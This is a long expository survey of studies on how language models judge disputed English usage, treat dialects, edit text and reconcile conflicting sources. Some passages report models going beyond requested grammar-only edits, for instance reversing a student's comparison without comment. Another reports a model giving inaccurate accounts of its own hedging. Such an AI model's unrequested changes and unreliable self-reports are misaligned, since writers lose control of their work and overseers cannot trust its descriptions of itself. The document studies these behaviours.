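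| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and laypeople | ChatGPT's agreement with linguists | Laypeople's agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against a reference sentence | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choosing from a pair | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

Qiu and colleagues' best single estimate is that ChatGPT agreed with linguists 89 percent of the time, based on the pair task, the most sensitive of the three tasks. By the same calculation, laypeople agreed with linguists 91 percent of the time. ChatGPT's mistakes were odd, though. It nearly always chose "Who asked who the hell out?" over "Who the hell asked who out?", while more than 90 percent of people chose the opposite.

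Qiu and colleagues used a February 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may well score higher. But even a perfect score would be little evidence about disputed usage, because usage disputes are about forms that competent speakers use, and no competent speaker writes "He seems to that Kim solved the problem." The researchers wanted to know how grammatical each sentence was, not whether it fitted social norms.

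Linguists accept "Who the hell asked who out?", one of the study's sentences, but a strict usage guide would change the second "who" to "whom." A model could agree with the linguists about that sentence without knowing that any guide objects to it. The study's prompt asked ChatGPT to "serve as a linguist." A model told to act as a copy editor might apply different rules, but the study did not test that.

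### Asking a model for "correct" language

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real usage dispute by testing whether models use gender-neutral words when a prompt asks for "correct" or "natural" language. One set of sentences involved role nouns, such as "congressperson," "congresswoman" and "congressman," and the other involved singular "they" for a named person.

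Each test used a sentence with a gap, such as "Hayden left ____ computer on." The researchers wrote 40 sentences for pronouns and 52 for role nouns, and combined each with 40 names. They began each prompt with an opening such as "Assume you want to use language that is correct," then asked the model for the best word to fill the gap. Seven openings named positive qualities such as correctness. Others told the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative, or described an attitude, such as wanting language that is "inclusive" or in line with "traditional values."

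The researchers did not collect written answers. They looked up the probability that the model gave to each competing form and calculated the neutral form's share:

p(neutral | i) = p(vᵣ | i) / Σ p(v | i)

Here i is the prompt, vᵣ is the gender-neutral form, and the sum covers every form v in the set, such as "their," "her" and "his." Suppose a model gives "their" a probability of 0.02, "her" 0.05 and "his" 0.13. The neutral share is 0.02 divided by 0.20, or 10 percent. Dividing by the sum leaves out words like "the," which could also fill the gap but have nothing to do with gender.

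The researchers then compared the shares that different openings produced for the same sentence and name. If "their" gets 10 percent with a prompt for correct language, 8 percent with one for a conservative tone and 25 percent with one for a progressive tone, "correct" is closer to "conservative." They used a paired t-test over all the sentences and names to check whether a model's "correct" was significantly closer to "conservative" or to "progressive."

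The researchers tested nine models: three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three small versions of Meta's Llama. They left two of the Flan-T5 models out of the pronoun comparison because those models did not use "they" more for progressive prompts than for conservative ones.

For singular "they," prompts asking for correct or natural language produced results closest to those from the conservative prompts. For role nouns, comparing these prompts with the "progressive" and "conservative" ones gave mixed results. When the prompts described attitudes instead, results for the positive qualities were closer to the conservative side in almost every case, for both pronouns and role nouns. Watson and colleagues conclude that a neutral-sounding request for correct language can carry a political slant. They suggest that role nouns gave mixed results because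 words like "congressperson" are more widely accepted than singular "they."

The pattern in these models is clear, but it may not be political. "Correct" and "conservative" may both lead a model to the form that was most common in its training text. Half of the names are also clearly masculine or feminine, such as David and Mary. If nobody has said which pronouns Mary uses, "Mary left her computer on" is the ordinary choice, and a low rate of "their" in that sentence does not indicate bias. The researchers did not analyze gendered names separately from neutral ones like Casey, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from sentences about Mary and David. They also did not test the less disputed use of "they" with words like "everyone."

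A second experiment tested whether the models were consistent. All six GPT and Llama models used more gender-neutral forms when the prompt mentioned a choice between forms, or asked for the "best" word rather than the "most likely" one, though some of the increases were small. Saying that Hayden uses they/them pronouns had by far the largest effect on pronouns. A model may therefore recommend a neutral word to someone who asks about it but use a gendered one in its own prose.

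The newest of the nine models, Llama 3.1, came out in 2024, and OpenAI no longer provides the GPT probabilities that the method needs. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. In the same group's follow-up, *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models revise sentences and justify the changes, but they covered only role nouns.

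Other tests suggest that newer models handle such pronouns much better. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were more than 95 percent accurate on nearly all newly coined pronouns, well above earlier models. *ProText* (2026) gives examples of models using "they" when a text does not state the writer's gender. In one, a shopper mentions a gift for "my husband," and Gemini's rewrite refers to "the customer" and "their husband." Newer models therefore use singular "they," but these tests did not measure whether the models consider it correct.

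### Dialects other than standard English

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), the most recent experiment on dialect, tests separately whether models recognize a form and whether they use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini read 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English and judged whether each contained any of five grammatical features, including double negatives and the "be" that marks a habit. Then they wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times, from a one-line summary of what the speaker had gone on to say.

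Gemini recognized the features well when it could reason before answering. Its best F1 score was 0.91 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds.) Without reasoning, its best score was 0.69, and with the simpler of two prompts, about two-thirds of the excerpts it flagged for a double negative did not contain one.

When Gemini wrote the next turn, however, reasoning did not make it use the dialect more. With reasoning on, only 5 percent of its turns had any of the five features, compared with 7 to 8 percent for Gemini without reasoning and for GPT-4.1 mini, and 14 percent for the real speakers. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 100 real turns. Replying in standard English is also not the same as calling the dialect wrong. But the experiment shows that the knowledge of a form a model displays when asked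 may have little effect on its ordinary writing.

Double negatives seem to push models toward standard English more than other features of African American English do. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a standard version. Six open-weight models were given the start of a tweet and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room."

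Across the whole set, all six models assigned higher probability to the standard endings, even after a beginning in African American English. The gap was widest for features of sentence structure, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody." The models differed more when prompted to choose the better ending. Google's Gemma 3 picked the dialect ending 63 percent of the time, a DeepSeek model picked each about equally often, and the other four mostly picked the standard one.

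Part of this preference for standard English may come from how the researchers made the pairs. People wrote the tweets, but Gemini wrote the standard versions, and models may predict another model's text more easily than a person's.

The dialect also affected whether the models labeled a tweet positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the label changed for 13 to 48 percent of tweets when the same content appeared in standard English, even after the researchers excluded tweets whose label was unstable within the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also cites 2024 work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that prejudice against the dialect persisted in models after training had reduced their overt racial bias. The prejudice affected the models' judgments about people's character and employability. A user who writes "I ain't got no hot water" could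 therefore get a worse answer about the boiler even if the model never comments on the grammar.

Researchers do not yet know which stage of training produces the preference for standard English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) sets out tests of whether models learn it by imitating answers written in standard English or from later training on people's preferences among answers. De Timmerman and colleagues cite evidence that the later training contributes. Developers use reward models to score answers during that stage, and a 2025 study found that reward models gave lower scores to answers in African American English.

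Accepting a user's dialect does not require a model to answer in it. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower the more features of the dialect the chatbots used. In another study, African American users felt alienated when a writing tool failed to recognize the dialect and when it tried to imitate it. These findings are a reason for a model to leave "ain't" in a user's writing, but not a reason to use it in replies.

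Models also lean toward formal English in ways unrelated to race. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions from richer and poorer communities. They then compared the models' continuations with the originals on 94 features of style. The models adapted their style only slightly and tended to match the richer communities better.

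*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that "should," "have to" and "can't" appear less often in AI-written text than in people's writing, while "cannot" appears at least as often. The overall rate of such words in AI-written text is within the range found in published books. "Can't" and "cannot" are both correct, so a model that favors "cannot" is following a convention of formal prose, and a writer who learns from its text may conclude that "can't" is a mistake.

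Naming a standard in the prompt may not be enough to prevent this. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) includes one person's report that ChatGPT often goes back to American English after he asks for British. This is only an anecdote, but anyone who works in British English can check for the problem by searching the output for American spellings such as "color".

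### Edits that hide a ruling

A user who asks whether "to significantly reduce" is wrong can read the answer and disagree with it. But if the model moves the adverb without comment while editing a report, the user may never learn that it applied a rule, or may conclude that the original was a mistake.

Automatic correction systems had this problem before chatbots did. The writing-software company Grammarly says in an undated account that these systems could replace singular "they" with a masculine pronoun, or accept "they" only as a plural. The company suspected that the systems' training data had too few examples of singular "they." *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that Claude 4 often changed pronouns that did not seem to match the subject's gender.

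The most detailed evidence on how current chatbots edit comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026). The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions, ranging from improving the essay in general to making only necessary corrections or fixing only the grammar.

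The models changed the wording far more than the students did. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much word frequencies differ between two texts, and is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's versions scored above 0.7.

Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models increased the use of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and reduced pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. The researchers also converted each essay into numbers that represent its meaning. By this measure, even the minimal and grammar-only edits changed the essays substantially, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions made smaller changes in many directions.

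For example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In one of the grammar-only edits, Claude Haiku changed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," which reverses it, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also cut "perhaps," so the conclusion sounds more certain than the student was. "Perks" and "cons" are informal rather than incorrect, but a student who asked only for a grammar check could easily assume both words were errors.

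The study probably exaggerates how much a model changes an essay when asked only to fix the grammar. The experts' comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to correct only the grammar was also reading advice to change the content. But the comments can't explain all of the change, because the models' edits altered the essays' emotional tone even more without them. Professional copy editors would also be a fairer comparison than students, who may be reluctant to change their own work.

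The researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them could use GPT-4o mini, and about half of those had it write much of the essay. Compared with the people who had no chatbot, these heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. The share of their essays that took no side was also 69 percent higher. Because they chose how much to use the chatbot, they may have differed from the others to begin with.

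The heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, so a developer could not rely on satisfaction ratings to detect this kind of change. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no chatbot. This is mild evidence that a model should tell writers about a disputed form and let them decide, rather than change it for them.

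Neither part of the study measured correction of acceptable forms. A count of adjectives cannot show whether a model moved the adverb in a split infinitive or deleted a serial comma that the writer's style manual requires. Someone would have to check whether each edit fixed a real error or changed a form that authorities accept.

### Tests that are still missing

A search in December 2026 found no published test that compares current models' answers about named usage disputes with how authorities divide on them, though it may have missed one. Even research on a disputed form often measures something other than judgments of correctness. For example, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests reading ability by comparing how well models and trained people tell singular "they" from plural "they."

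A good test would ask about both settled and disputed questions. A model that always answers "experts disagree" would do well on the serial comma but fail on "ain't" in a cover letter. One that always gives a firm ruling would have the opposite problem. The test should also vary the wording, because the same model might answer differently when asked "Is this correct?" and "Do authorities agree about this?"

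It would also need an editing task, because a model might explain split infinitives accurately when asked and still remove every one it finds. The researchers could give the model a report containing "to significantly reduce costs," ask it to correct only the errors, and see whether it changes the phrase and whether it tells the writer why.

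## How AI models report sources that conflict

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A search for "split infinitive" can return a current style manual, a teacher's handout and a scan of a nineteenth-century guide, and the model has to turn them into one reply. Nobody seems to have tested current models on specific usage disputes, but several groups have tested how models handle conflicting sources on other subjects.

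### Five types of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right reply depends on why the sources disagree. They sort search results into five types, including one for results that don't conflict.

| Type | Example question | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, without other views or doubts |
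| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | One answer that combines the partial ones, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of each side |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The newest figure, with older ones optional |
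| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The reliable answer only |

The researchers distinguish complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. For example, two articles that give opposite answers about whether buses are faster than cars can both be right if they describe different cities.

The test has 458 questions, with about nine search results each. Two annotators labeled every question separately and then settled their differences, and a third checked the result. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for 5. The researchers picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers do not measure how common conflicts are in ordinary searches.

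With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the right kind of reply 59 to 68 percent of the time. When a question had a single correct answer, though, 87 to 92 percent of the replies contained it. The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models, gave the right kind of reply when it could reason before answering.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model first identifies the type | Researchers supply the type |
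|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Models score low on conflicting opinions mostly because they express false certainty. In a sample of failed replies, Cattan and colleagues found that models gave only one view, or gave several but strongly favored one. Having the model identify the type of conflict first doubled the score. The doubled score was still below the one in the last column because models often picked the wrong type. The most accurate model picked the right type 65 percent of the time.

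That extra step also made replies slightly worse when the sources agreed. Models sometimes hedged on such questions or mentioned answers that did not belong, which is close to false balance. The step improved performance by 37 percentage points on questions with conflicting opinions and reduced it by about 4 on questions without a conflict. If both errors are equally bad, the step stops being worthwhile once a model gets about ten settled questions for every disputed one. That estimate is rough, since the loss amounts to six questions, but most everyday questions about English are settled. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

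### Where the usage disputes fit

The objection to split infinitives looks outdated, because most of the guides that reject them are old. But the newest source is not always the best, and a 2011 business English textbook still rejected the form 28 years after Chicago's editors had stopped objecting to it. A model needs several recent guides to see that the old opinion has lost its support, whereas one reliable recent source is enough for a count of countries.

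AP style omits the serial comma in simple lists, and Chicago style requires it. These rules don't conflict, since anyone can agree that each manual has the rule it does. A model can give both rules to a user who has named no manual, but a user who follows AP style needs only the AP rule. Garner's view that writers in general should use the comma does conflict with The Times's advice to avoid it.

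Singular "they" involves three types. Chicago's 2017 ruling on "everyone" is outdated, AP's separate rules for "everyone" and for a nonbinary colleague are complementary, and people hold conflicting opinions about whether to use the pronoun for that colleague. The scheme allows one label per question, so a model would have to divide the question before applying the scheme.

The dictionary entries and the guides' advice on non-literal "literally" largely complement each other. Opinions conflict only over whether the use is a mistake.

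Using "ain't" in a cover letter belongs under "no conflict," and the scheme rightly calls for a direct answer. A model could still misclassify a linguist's defense of the word as an opposing view on whether to use it there.

The scheme's main weakness when applied to usage is that it ignores proportions. It calls for the same neutral summary whether a panel splits 55 to 45 or one author in forty dissents. Koehler's experiments suggest that in the second case, readers would underestimate how much the experts agree.

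### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an answer makes claims that some of its sources support and others contradict. Many older fact-checking measures miss these contradictions because they count a claim as supported if any source backs it. Some other measures test whether an answer covers the range of opinions.

A model first breaks the answer into short claims. It then compares each claim with each source and labels the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. If D⁺ is the set of sources that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it, the claim is in conflict when neither set is empty. The researchers calculate two scores, and lower is better for both:

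ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = the average, over all claims, of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

The vertical bars mean the number of sources in the set. Suppose a model has five style manuals. Three, including Chicago's, require the serial comma, and two omit it. The model answers, "Lists need a comma before 'and.' Chicago style requires it." Three manuals support the first claim and two contradict it, so its ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Only Chicago's manual is relevant to the second claim, so its ratio is 0. The answer's count score is 0.5 and its ratio score is 0.2. Deleting the first sentence would bring both scores to 0, so the measure can reward an answer that stays within a named standard. A source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so "Some manuals require the comma and others omit it" would also score 0.

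The labeling is fairly reliable. On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized 90 percent of the conflicts and 98 percent of the cases without one. It was weaker on contentious questions from the web, where it reported a conflict in 13 of the 79 cases that had none. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. With a plain prompt, 51 to 54 percent of the claims in the reports were in conflict. An instruction to hedge and acknowledge disagreements lowered that share by less than two percentage points for each model. Longer, stricter instructions worked no better overall, and one model, Qwen3, did worse with them than with the plain prompt.

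This result may differ from Cattan's finding that a prompt can help a great deal because Cattan's team judged each reply as a whole, while ConflictScore rates each claim separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that the stricter instructions produced pairs of claims such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y," which are balanced together but may each count as taking one side. If so, the measure sometimes penalizes accurate attribution, possibly including statements like "Chicago style requires it."

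The researchers also used the scores as feedback. Four models answered questions about common misconceptions using web pages, then tried again after being told where the pages conflicted. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. But one model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. It had first answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched because several official-looking pages described chewing as illegal.

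ConflictScore also gives every source equal weight, so a usage guide from 1870 would count as much as one from 2010.

### Clinical guidelines that disagree

Medicine is a useful contrast, because further evidence could settle many of its conflicts. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. For each question, it retrieves three passages from a library of 87 clinical guidelines and reference works, and a small model writes an answer with citations. Nurses have not yet tried the prototype in their work.

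While checking answers that seemed unfaithful to their sources, Ren found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages disagreed. One text from the World Health Organization (WHO) says the active phase of labour starts when the cervix has opened to 4 cm, while another says 5 cm. A handbook for midwives advises women who vomit within three hours of taking emergency contraceptive pills to repeat the dose, but WHO guidance on the same kinds of pill sets the limit at two hours.

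An automatic check had marked these answers as model errors, because following either passage meant contradicting the other. Tests of faithfulness to sources can therefore count a conflict in the library as an error by the model. Ren found these conflicts only among answers that had failed the check, so the audit does not show how common they are.

Neither passage about labour gives a reason for the difference. If WHO adopted 5 cm after new research, the model should use that figure. Ren leaves open whether an assistant should prefer the latest protocol, prefer the local one, show both or warn the user, and wants clinicians to help decide. Showing both would be honest, but a midwife would still have to decide when to start the chart that tracks active labour.

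Sources conflict on how to treat chronic fatigue syndrome, and their dates only partly resolve the conflict. Graded exercise therapy increases a patient's activity in fixed steps. Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, reports that the British guideline body NICE ruled against this therapy in 2021, reversing its 2007 guideline. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, published a report in 2023. According to a summary by Chen's question-answering system, the report found low-certainty evidence that structured activity helps some patients in the short term, based on a different reading of the PACE trial.

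NICE's 2021 guideline replaces its 2007 one, so a model can ignore the older advice unless the user asks about its history. The German report is newer still but does not replace NICE's guideline. A model that always followed the newest source would give a doctor in London the wrong account of British guidance.

Chen's system relies on a hand-written list of four known conflicts, with the sources on each side. When a question matches an entry and the retrieved passages disagree, the system prompts the model to report both positions and name their sources. If the passages agree, the system notes the consensus in the prompt. For other questions, it ranks passages about the conflicts lower to keep them out of the answers.

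The system scored 92.5 percent on questions about conflicting guidelines. Grok-4.20, the model it is built on, scored 87.6 percent by itself, and the best of the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.4 percent. The gain is modest, and Chen built both the list and the test. Chen also overstates the gain in one example, which says Grok missed NICE's ruling on exercise therapy. Grok's quoted answer states the ruling clearly and omits only the German view. That omission may be reasonable if a British doctor asks whether the therapy is "still recommended."

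Other medical conflicts appear only when a patient has two conditions at once. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) turned the recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on one class of drugs into logical rules, then used software to find pairs that clash. Only 37 pairs gave opposite advice about exactly the same patients. In another 115, a general recommendation clashed with one for a subgroup. But 2,442 pairs clashed only where two groups of patients overlapped, as when someone has both kidney disease, which is a reason to prescribe the drug, and low blood pressure, which is a reason not to.

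General-purpose models were poor at finding these conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.30, while the researchers' own system scored 0.86. However, that system had also supplied the test's candidate pairs, which experts then checked. Usage rules can conflict in the same way. An editor can follow both "don't split infinitives" and "don't change the author's meaning" until they reach a sentence such as "He failed to completely understand it."

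### Conflicts that a model should decide

In November 2026, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, published a test of eight models on 3,602 questions, each accompanied by two to four summaries of medical studies. Reviewers had sorted the questions into four groups:

- **Compatible:** the findings agree or add to each other.
- **Apparent conflict:** the findings seem opposed, but the conditions of the studies explain why. For example, a form of cholesterol increased the release of a protein in one type of human cell but not in another.
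- **Substantive conflict:** the findings are opposed and the summaries do not explain why. Some studies in rats, for example, found that a heart hormone stimulates the kidney enzyme renin, while others found that it inhibits it.
- **Insufficient evidence:** the studies do not answer the question.

The models tended to label conflicts as less serious than they were. On average, they labeled 30 percent of the apparent conflicts as compatible and 35 percent of the substantive ones as apparent. They labeled about half of each kind correctly, compared with 81 percent of the compatible cases. The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, labeled 79 percent of all the questions correctly.

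For a substantive conflict, the test requires a model to commit to the best-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Reviewers chose that conclusion by the strength of the evidence, preferring a randomized trial to a preliminary finding, for instance, and kept only questions on which one side was clearly better supported. Even when the researchers told the models the type of conflict and how to handle it, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion only 4 to 34 percent of the time.

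In 69 percent of these failures, the model did not commit to any main conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did best, more often chose a conclusion that one of the studies supported but the reviewers had not picked. It did this in 42 percent of its failures. Some of those choices may be defensible, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the evidence can have partial support.

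Cattan's scheme groups contradictory research findings with conflicting opinions and calls for a neutral summary, which Zhang's test counts as a failure. An evenhanded account of the rat studies would therefore pass Cattan's test and fail Zhang's. Zhang's rule is better when one body of evidence is clearly stronger, because a reader who sees only a list of opposing studies cannot tell which to believe. On the serial comma, however, the same rule would lead a model to say with false certainty that either AP or Chicago is right.

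Most usage disputes resemble the apparent conflicts, since the setting often explains why two authorities differ. A model that misses such a conflict may omit the conditions an authority attaches to its advice. For example, it might say that AP and Chicago both accept singular "they" without mentioning that AP prefers rewording in sentences about "everyone."

### An audit for missing hedges

Developers may also want to find out when a model leaves out qualifications, without guessing the subjects in advance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a method for this kind of search. One model proposes a pattern in another model's behavior, such as "it doesn't hedge when asked about cooking times," and tests the idea by sending the other model batches of prompts.

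An auditor who tests enough patterns will find some by luck. The method, called DISCO, therefore limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported patterns that are expected to be false. Each batch gives a p-value, which is small when the result would be unlikely if the pattern did not exist. DISCO converts it into a second number:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the auditor sets in advance. E works like the return on a one-dollar bet that the pattern is real. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 turns the dollar into five dollars, while a p-value of 1 leaves 50 cents. The auditor multiplies the returns from successive batches. To keep the false discovery rate at 10 percent after testing K patterns, the basic rule is to report the largest group of k patterns that have each earned at least K/(0.1 × k) dollars. If the auditor has tested 20 patterns and wants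 to report 10, each needs at least 20 dollars.

In one experiment, a Gemini model looked for situations in which a GPT model answered without hedging words. DISCO reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up on 100 new prompts. When the Gemini model asked the GPT model about its own behavior, it reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up. Developers should therefore not rely on a model's own account of when it hedges.

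The experiment looked for missing hedging words, but these don't reliably show that a model has stated a contested claim too firmly. "AP style leaves out the last comma in a simple list" needs no hedge. "Some readers might possibly find 'ain't' a little informal" has several, but it would still mislead someone writing a cover letter. To find false certainty about usage, Madras and colleagues' method would need questions on which authorities are known to disagree, and a score for whether each answer describes the disagreement accurately.

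### What carries over to usage

Checking why sources disagree is as useful in English usage as in medicine. Before telling a user that authorities conflict, a model should check whether they are discussing the same use of a word in the same setting, and whether each ruling is still current.

Chen's list of known conflicts could also be adapted to usage disputes. An editor could record each authority's position and the year of the ruling, and update the entry when a new edition appears. A model with access to the list would be less likely to repeat Chicago's 2017 advice on "everyone." The list would need to show how many authorities take each side, or "ain't" could look as disputed as the serial comma.

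A manual's newer edition takes precedence over its older one, just as the newer of NICE's two guidelines does. But publication dates don't settle disagreements between different publishers' manuals, so a new AP stylebook doesn't overrule Chicago, and the German report didn't overrule NICE for the same reason.

The quality of the evidence helps even less in choosing between house styles. Both WHO texts are meant to keep births safe, so a good study could show that one threshold leads to better results and give midwives everywhere a reason to adopt it. A study might also show that readers misunderstand fewer lists when writers use the serial comma. That would give AP a reason to change its rule, but until it did, "red, white and blue" would still be correct in AP style.

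Some medical conflicts resemble usage disputes in that evidence alone can't settle them. A trial can measure how much a drug protects the kidneys and how often it makes patients faint, and a model can report those results in full, but the patient and doctor still have to decide how much risk of fainting to accept.

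## How to measure how far authorities agree

The five usage disputes differ in who disagrees and in what could end the disagreement.

| Dispute | Who disagrees | Over what question | Is opinion moving? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split infinitive | Older guides and some editors and teachers, against most current authorities | Is it an error? | Yes, and most authorities now accept it | Checking the dates of the guides |
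| Serial comma | Style manuals now in use | Does a simple list need the comma? | Little | The house manual, for one text; nothing, for English as a whole |
| Singular "they" | Older and newer editions, and people with different views of gender | Is each use right in formal writing? Should people use it for a nonbinary person? | Yes, quickly, toward acceptance | The newest edition, for house style; no reference book, for the political question |
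| Non-literal "literally" | Dictionaries and usage guides | What do people mean by it? Should a careful writer use it? | Not measurably, among the guides | Separating the two questions, except for whether the use is a mistake |
| "Ain't" and double negatives | Linguists and usage guides, but only on the surface | Are they grammatical in a dialect? Do they suit formal writing? | Slowly, toward tolerance in a few settings | Naming the dialect and the setting |

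A more exact question removes some of the disagreement in every dispute. For the serial comma, the remaining disagreement is a choice between house rules. For "literally" and the nonbinary "they," it is normative. For "ain't" in a cover letter, almost none remains.

Counting authorities helps someone who asks whether "to significantly reduce" is an error, because that person needs to know how most authorities judge it, and anyone with the books can check a claim about what most of them say. It doesn't help a journalist who has to follow AP style.

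### Choosing the authorities

The person counting should write down the exact form, the setting and the rule for choosing authorities before reading any verdicts, because the choice of authorities can change the result a great deal. In *Determining Levels of Prescriptivism in American English Usage Guides*, Smith (2024) rated how strictly 11 guides enforced eight traditional rules. He took nine from the most recent American guides in the Leiden database, which Kostadinova also used, and added *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of English Usage* and *The Elements of Style* because they are popular and influential. Those two were the most lenient and the strictest of the 11, so the guides would have looked more alike without them.

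Only current editions should count. In the 2009 edition of *Woe Is I*, Patricia O'Conner called singular "they" a mistake. Her 2019 edition approves it with words like "someone." Smith rated the older edition, and he points out that his rating no longer describes her advice.

Several books from one publisher may also need to share a vote. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models represent differing opinions, warns that equal weights are sensitive to how one divides the sources. Splitting one perspective in two gives it more influence, even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, counting three Oxford books and one Chicago book separately gives Oxford three votes to Chicago's one.

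Some authorities will have no entry on the form. The Leiden database has 77 British and American guides, and Kostadinova lists how many discuss each problem: 62 for the split infinitive, 59 for singular "they," 47 for "literally," 44 for double negatives and 39 for "ain't." About half have nothing on "ain't," but their authors did not necessarily accept it; some may have thought no reader needed the warning. A count should report these authorities separately. The serial comma is not on the list, so anyone counting opinions on it has to use style manuals instead.

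### Coding the verdicts

Kostadinova used the simplest labels: an authority accepts the form, restricts it to some settings, or rejects it. Smith used a four-point scale for how strictly a guide's author upholds a traditional rule. A score of 1 means the author approves of breaking the rule in any context, and 4 means the author upholds it in every context. Authors whose answer depends on context get a 2 if they lean toward breaking the rule and a 3 if they lean toward following it. For a form the rule forbids, 1 corresponds to accepting, 2 and 3 to restricting, and 4 to rejecting.

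Two people scored every guide on every rule, and Smith averaged their scores, so some results are halves. The table shows five of the eight rules.

| Traditional rule | Most lenient guide | Strictest guide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Between you and me," never "I" | 2.5 | 4 | 3.50 |
| "Fewer," not "less," with things one can count | 2.5 | 4 | 3.32 |
| "Different from," not "than" or "to" | 1 | 4 | 2.64 |
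| No singular "they" | 1 | 4 | 2.50 |
| "None" always takes a singular verb | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |

An average can hide disagreement. The eleven authors' scores for singular "they" averaged 2.50, the same result as if every author had been lukewarm. But Pam Peters accepted it outright in 2004, while O'Conner's 2009 edition was the least accepting. A report should therefore give the number of authorities under each label. Scores for the split infinitive ranged only from 1 to 3, so none of the guides upheld that rule everywhere.

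Smith's two raters were himself and a doctoral student in applied linguistics whom he had trained. They gave the same score in 61 of 86 cases, or 71 percent, and came within one point of each other in 81. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Smith reports 0.61, which implies that chance would have given about 26 percent agreement. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses came to 0.71. These values are high enough to show that people can code usage advice. But Smith both designed the scale and used it, and raters who knew only the instructions might agree less often.

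Only five of the 86 pairs of scores differed by more than one point, and four of those concerned "none." Smith had defined the rule in its most extreme form, that "none" is always singular. Many authors reject that rule but still recommend a singular verb in some sentences. Jeremy Butterfield's edition of Fowler's, for example, calls the rule a mistake but advises using a singular verb "where appropriate." One rater may score the rejection while the other scores the advice. A narrower question, such as whether "None of them are ready" is acceptable in a report, would probably have prevented most of these differences.

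Vague remarks about other people are also hard to code. According to *Splendidly prejudiced*, usage guides commonly contain statements that "some writers" or even "many writers" use a form that "some readers" notice and dislike. Such statements don't give the guide's own verdict, so a coder should look for the advice that follows them.

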